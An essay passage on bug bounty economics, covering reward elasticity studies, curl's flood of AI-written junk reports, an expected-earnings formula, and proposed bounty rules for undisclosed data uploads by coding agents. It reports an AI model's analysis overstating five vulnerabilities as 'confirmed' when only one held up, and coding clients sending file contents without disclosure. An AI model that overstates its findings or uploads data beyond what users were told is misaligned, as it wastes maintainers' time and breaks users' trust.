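A bounty can cost less than hiring staff. A 2013 study by Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner found that, over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. These reports accounted for roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities that each browser fixed. Each programme cost about as much per year as one well-paid security engineer, and one engineer seems unlikely to have found as many. But a vendor also has to pay people to read all the reports that earn nothing.

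Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied what happens when a vendor pays more. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. The researchers compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July, using data on 957 bugs from 487 people.

After Google increased its rewards, the number of bugs rose by about 13 a month, or 37%. The increase may not have caused all of this rise, since tests for a sudden jump in the total were inconclusive. The evidence for an effect was better for the most important systems, where the number rose by three a month. Two Google programmes with unchanged rewards saw no significant rise.

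The study measures the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. For bugs rated high or critical, the monthly number rose 55%, from 9.88 to 15.33, while the average payment rose 230%, from about $2,292 to $7,558, giving an elasticity of 0.24. The elasticity was 1.34 for reports of exceptional quality and 7.24 for the most important systems, though the latter had so few bugs that the plausible range ran from 2.2 to 32.

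A low elasticity makes extra findings expensive. Google's monthly spending on high and critical bugs rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, because it paid more for the bugs it would have received anyway. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in bugs reported, each additional bug cost about $17,000, which may still be worth paying for a flaw that exposes every customer's code.

Higher pay attracted a few very productive newcomers, though not more newcomers overall, and led experienced researchers to concentrate on more valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that many other participants find bugs incidentally while using a product and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile. That description would fit ferstar, who found ZCode's uploads while clearing disk space.

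Bounties also tend to produce less as they age. Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng's 2021 study of HackerOne data found that programmes received fewer valid reports over time. It also estimated that raising bounties brings in few extra reports, with an elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In 2017, Thomas Maillart and colleagues found that researchers tended to move to newly launched programmes, where easy bugs remained. A coding agent's bounty might decline more slowly than most because each release can add new flaws.

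All of these studies use data from before AI tools became good at finding bugs. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis at the end of 2024 for that reason. The studies' results are still useful for understanding how people respond to money, but probably not for predicting how many reports a vendor will receive. Google has already lowered some Chrome rewards, but according to SecurityWeek, it expects to spend more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

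### The flood at curl

AI quickly changed the reports submitted to the bug bounty for curl, a networking tool. The programme ran from April 2019 to 31 January 2026, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). For years, about 15% of submissions described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell to 5% while the number of submissions reached a record, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). The maintainers tried submission forms, reputation scores and detectors for AI-written text, but none worked well enough.

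Such reports take time to check because they look competent. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that good writing used to be a sign of careful work, but anyone can now produce a report in the right format. An engineer may need hours to prove that a well-described flaw doesn't exist.

After ending the bounty, curl moved its reports to GitHub, found that this worked badly, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without offering money. The volume of reports then doubled again, but the share of real vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. In the original post, Stenberg (2026) wrote that worthless AI reports were no longer a problem.

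Stenberg attributes the improvement to tooling rather than the end of the payments. When someone asked what curl had done differently, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Both may have helped. Ending the payments removed the incentive to submit junk for money, but it can't explain why so many good reports arrived.

Good reports caused a new problem, because somebody has to check them all and fix the flaws. curl refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest. Since 26 October it has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where others can help, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli and Errico (2026) describe the same shift more generally, with finding bugs no longer the only bottleneck because validating reports and shipping repairs don't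 speed up automatically.

The usual reply is that careful human checking keeps AI-assisted reports useful. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, the GitHub researcher Peter Stöckli says his team checks each finding itself, includes a working demonstration and helps with the repair. He says 95% of the flaws it reports get fixed. That is encouraging, but GitHub filters out most minor findings first, and maintainers know its researchers better than they would know a stranger.

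curl's own experience supports the case for checking. In May it received an analysis by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the maintainers accepted one, with low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

AI can help sort reports, but vendors shouldn't let it decide payments. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight language models on 240 bounty reports whose severity the vendor and researcher had already agreed on. The models' mistakes followed a pattern instead of cancelling out. If a model consistently overrates dramatically worded reports, researchers will learn to write that way.

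Human checking filters out false reports, but a team can still receive more true ones than it can handle. A large coding agent vendor can hire more engineers, so curl's decision is a weak reason for such a company to close its bounty. Reports about data behaviour should also be quicker to check than most. If the researcher supplies a script, the program's hash and a canary, an engineer can repeat the test on a clean machine in minutes, provided the remote settings haven't changed.

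### When is it worth looking?

A researcher who does this for a living will compare the bounty with other paid work. Suppose that the search takes *h* hours and has a probability *p* of finding a real problem. Someone else may report it first, with probability *d*. The vendor accepts that the problem is in scope with probability *q*, and pays *R*. The expected earnings per hour are

*p* × (1 − *d*) × *q* × *R* / *h*.

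Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours looking for a vulnerability, with a 20% chance of finding one and a 25% chance that any finding is a duplicate, and the vendor is certain to accept the finding otherwise. A $5,000 reward is then worth $18.75 an hour on average. If the researcher could earn $60 an hour elsewhere, the reward would have to be $16,000 to match that.

If the rules don't mention intended uploads, the researcher may see only a 50% chance that the vendor will accept a report of one. The necessary reward then doubles to $32,000, well above the $20,000 maximum that SpaceXAI announced in July. The vendor could create the same incentive at no cost by writing a clear rule.

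AI tools can push the necessary reward down or up. If they cut the work to four hours, a reward of $1,600 would be enough. But other researchers have the same tools, so the chance of a duplicate might rise to 80%, which would bring the necessary reward to $6,000. A vendor that cuts its rewards in proportion to the hours saved could end up with no researchers looking for vulnerabilities.

### Rules for a data behaviour category

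A vendor that wants reports about its own conduct should add a separate category to its bounty. These rules would cover the main gaps:

1. The vendor pays for any collection, transfer, storage or use of data that contradicts its policy, its documentation or a setting, or that none of them describes. It doesn't matter whether the vendor intended it, and no attacker is necessary.
2. The researcher supplies the program's hash, the settings reply and a capture or log, using only test data and their own account. A proven attempt counts even if the upload failed, as ferstar's did.
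3. The vendor pays the same amount whether it changes the software or the documentation.
4. The first person to repeat the finding independently receives a fifth of the reward. The repetition is valuable because the vendor can switch the behaviour off at any time.
5. If the vendor rejects a report or doesn't decide within 14 days, the researcher can take it to an outside judge.
6. The researcher may publish 30 days after submitting the report, or as soon as the vendor stops the behaviour, if that happens earlier.
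7. The safe harbour covers this research, including taking the client apart.

The amounts should be fixed in advance, so that the vendor can't decide afterwards that its own conduct was trivial. This scale is only an example:

| What the researcher proves | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The client sends file contents that a setting should have kept back | $20,000 | Grok Build with "Improve the model" off |
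| The client sends file contents that the documentation doesn't mention | $15,000 | ZCode's snapshots |
| The client sends undisclosed information about the user or machine | $3,000 | Claude Code's hidden markers |
| The documentation describes a harmless transfer wrongly | $250 | An outdated address for crash reports |

Paying for contradictions could encourage a vendor to avoid them by making its policy vaguer. The first rule therefore also covers transfers that the vendor hasn't described, and the judge should accept only descriptions that name the type of data and its purpose. The rules should also exclude employees and anyone they tip off, since an engineer could otherwise build an upload and have a friend collect the reward.

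Outside judges already exist for related disputes. In February 2026, a researcher appealed to MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CVE catalogue, because curl had refused to give a flaw a CVE number. MITRE agreed with curl, but only on 24 June, after 134 days and after asking the maintainers for the same explanation three times. A judge of disputes over how a coding agent handles data would need a deadline, perhaps two weeks. The vendor should pay the judge a fixed yearly fee in advance, and the vendor's customers should choose the judge. Otherwise the judge would have the same reason to be lenient as a reviewer the vendor picks.

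The publication deadline would be a bigger change. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but its rules set no deadline for giving the written confirmation they need. By contrast, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that when Claude finds flaws in open-source projects, the company tells the maintainers privately and later publishes the details on a set timeline. It could accept a similar timeline for reports about itself. If publishing a detail, such as the address of unprotected storage, would help criminals, the judge could allow a delay for that detail alone.

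These rules work best for testing what the client sends. Researchers can't search a vendor's servers, and Anthropic's rules forbid them from deliberately accessing data stored there. In Europe, researchers can partly get round this because the GDPR lets people request a copy of their personal data. A researcher could put their own name and address in a test file, wait until the vendor should have deleted it, and then request their data. If the vendor returns the file, it has broken its promise, but a missing file doesn't prove deletion because the vendor may have searched badly.

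If a vendor refuses these terms, a customer group or a fund could still offer the rewards. Zero Day Initiative's *How It Works* describes a commercial programme that already does this for ordinary flaws. The programme's staff verify a report, rate it and pay the researcher before they notify the vendor. The same arrangement would work for background uploads, since the evidence is on the researcher's own machine. The fund couldn't promise that the vendor won't sue, so it should limit the first rewards to captures of network traffic, which carry less legal risk than reverse-engineering the program.
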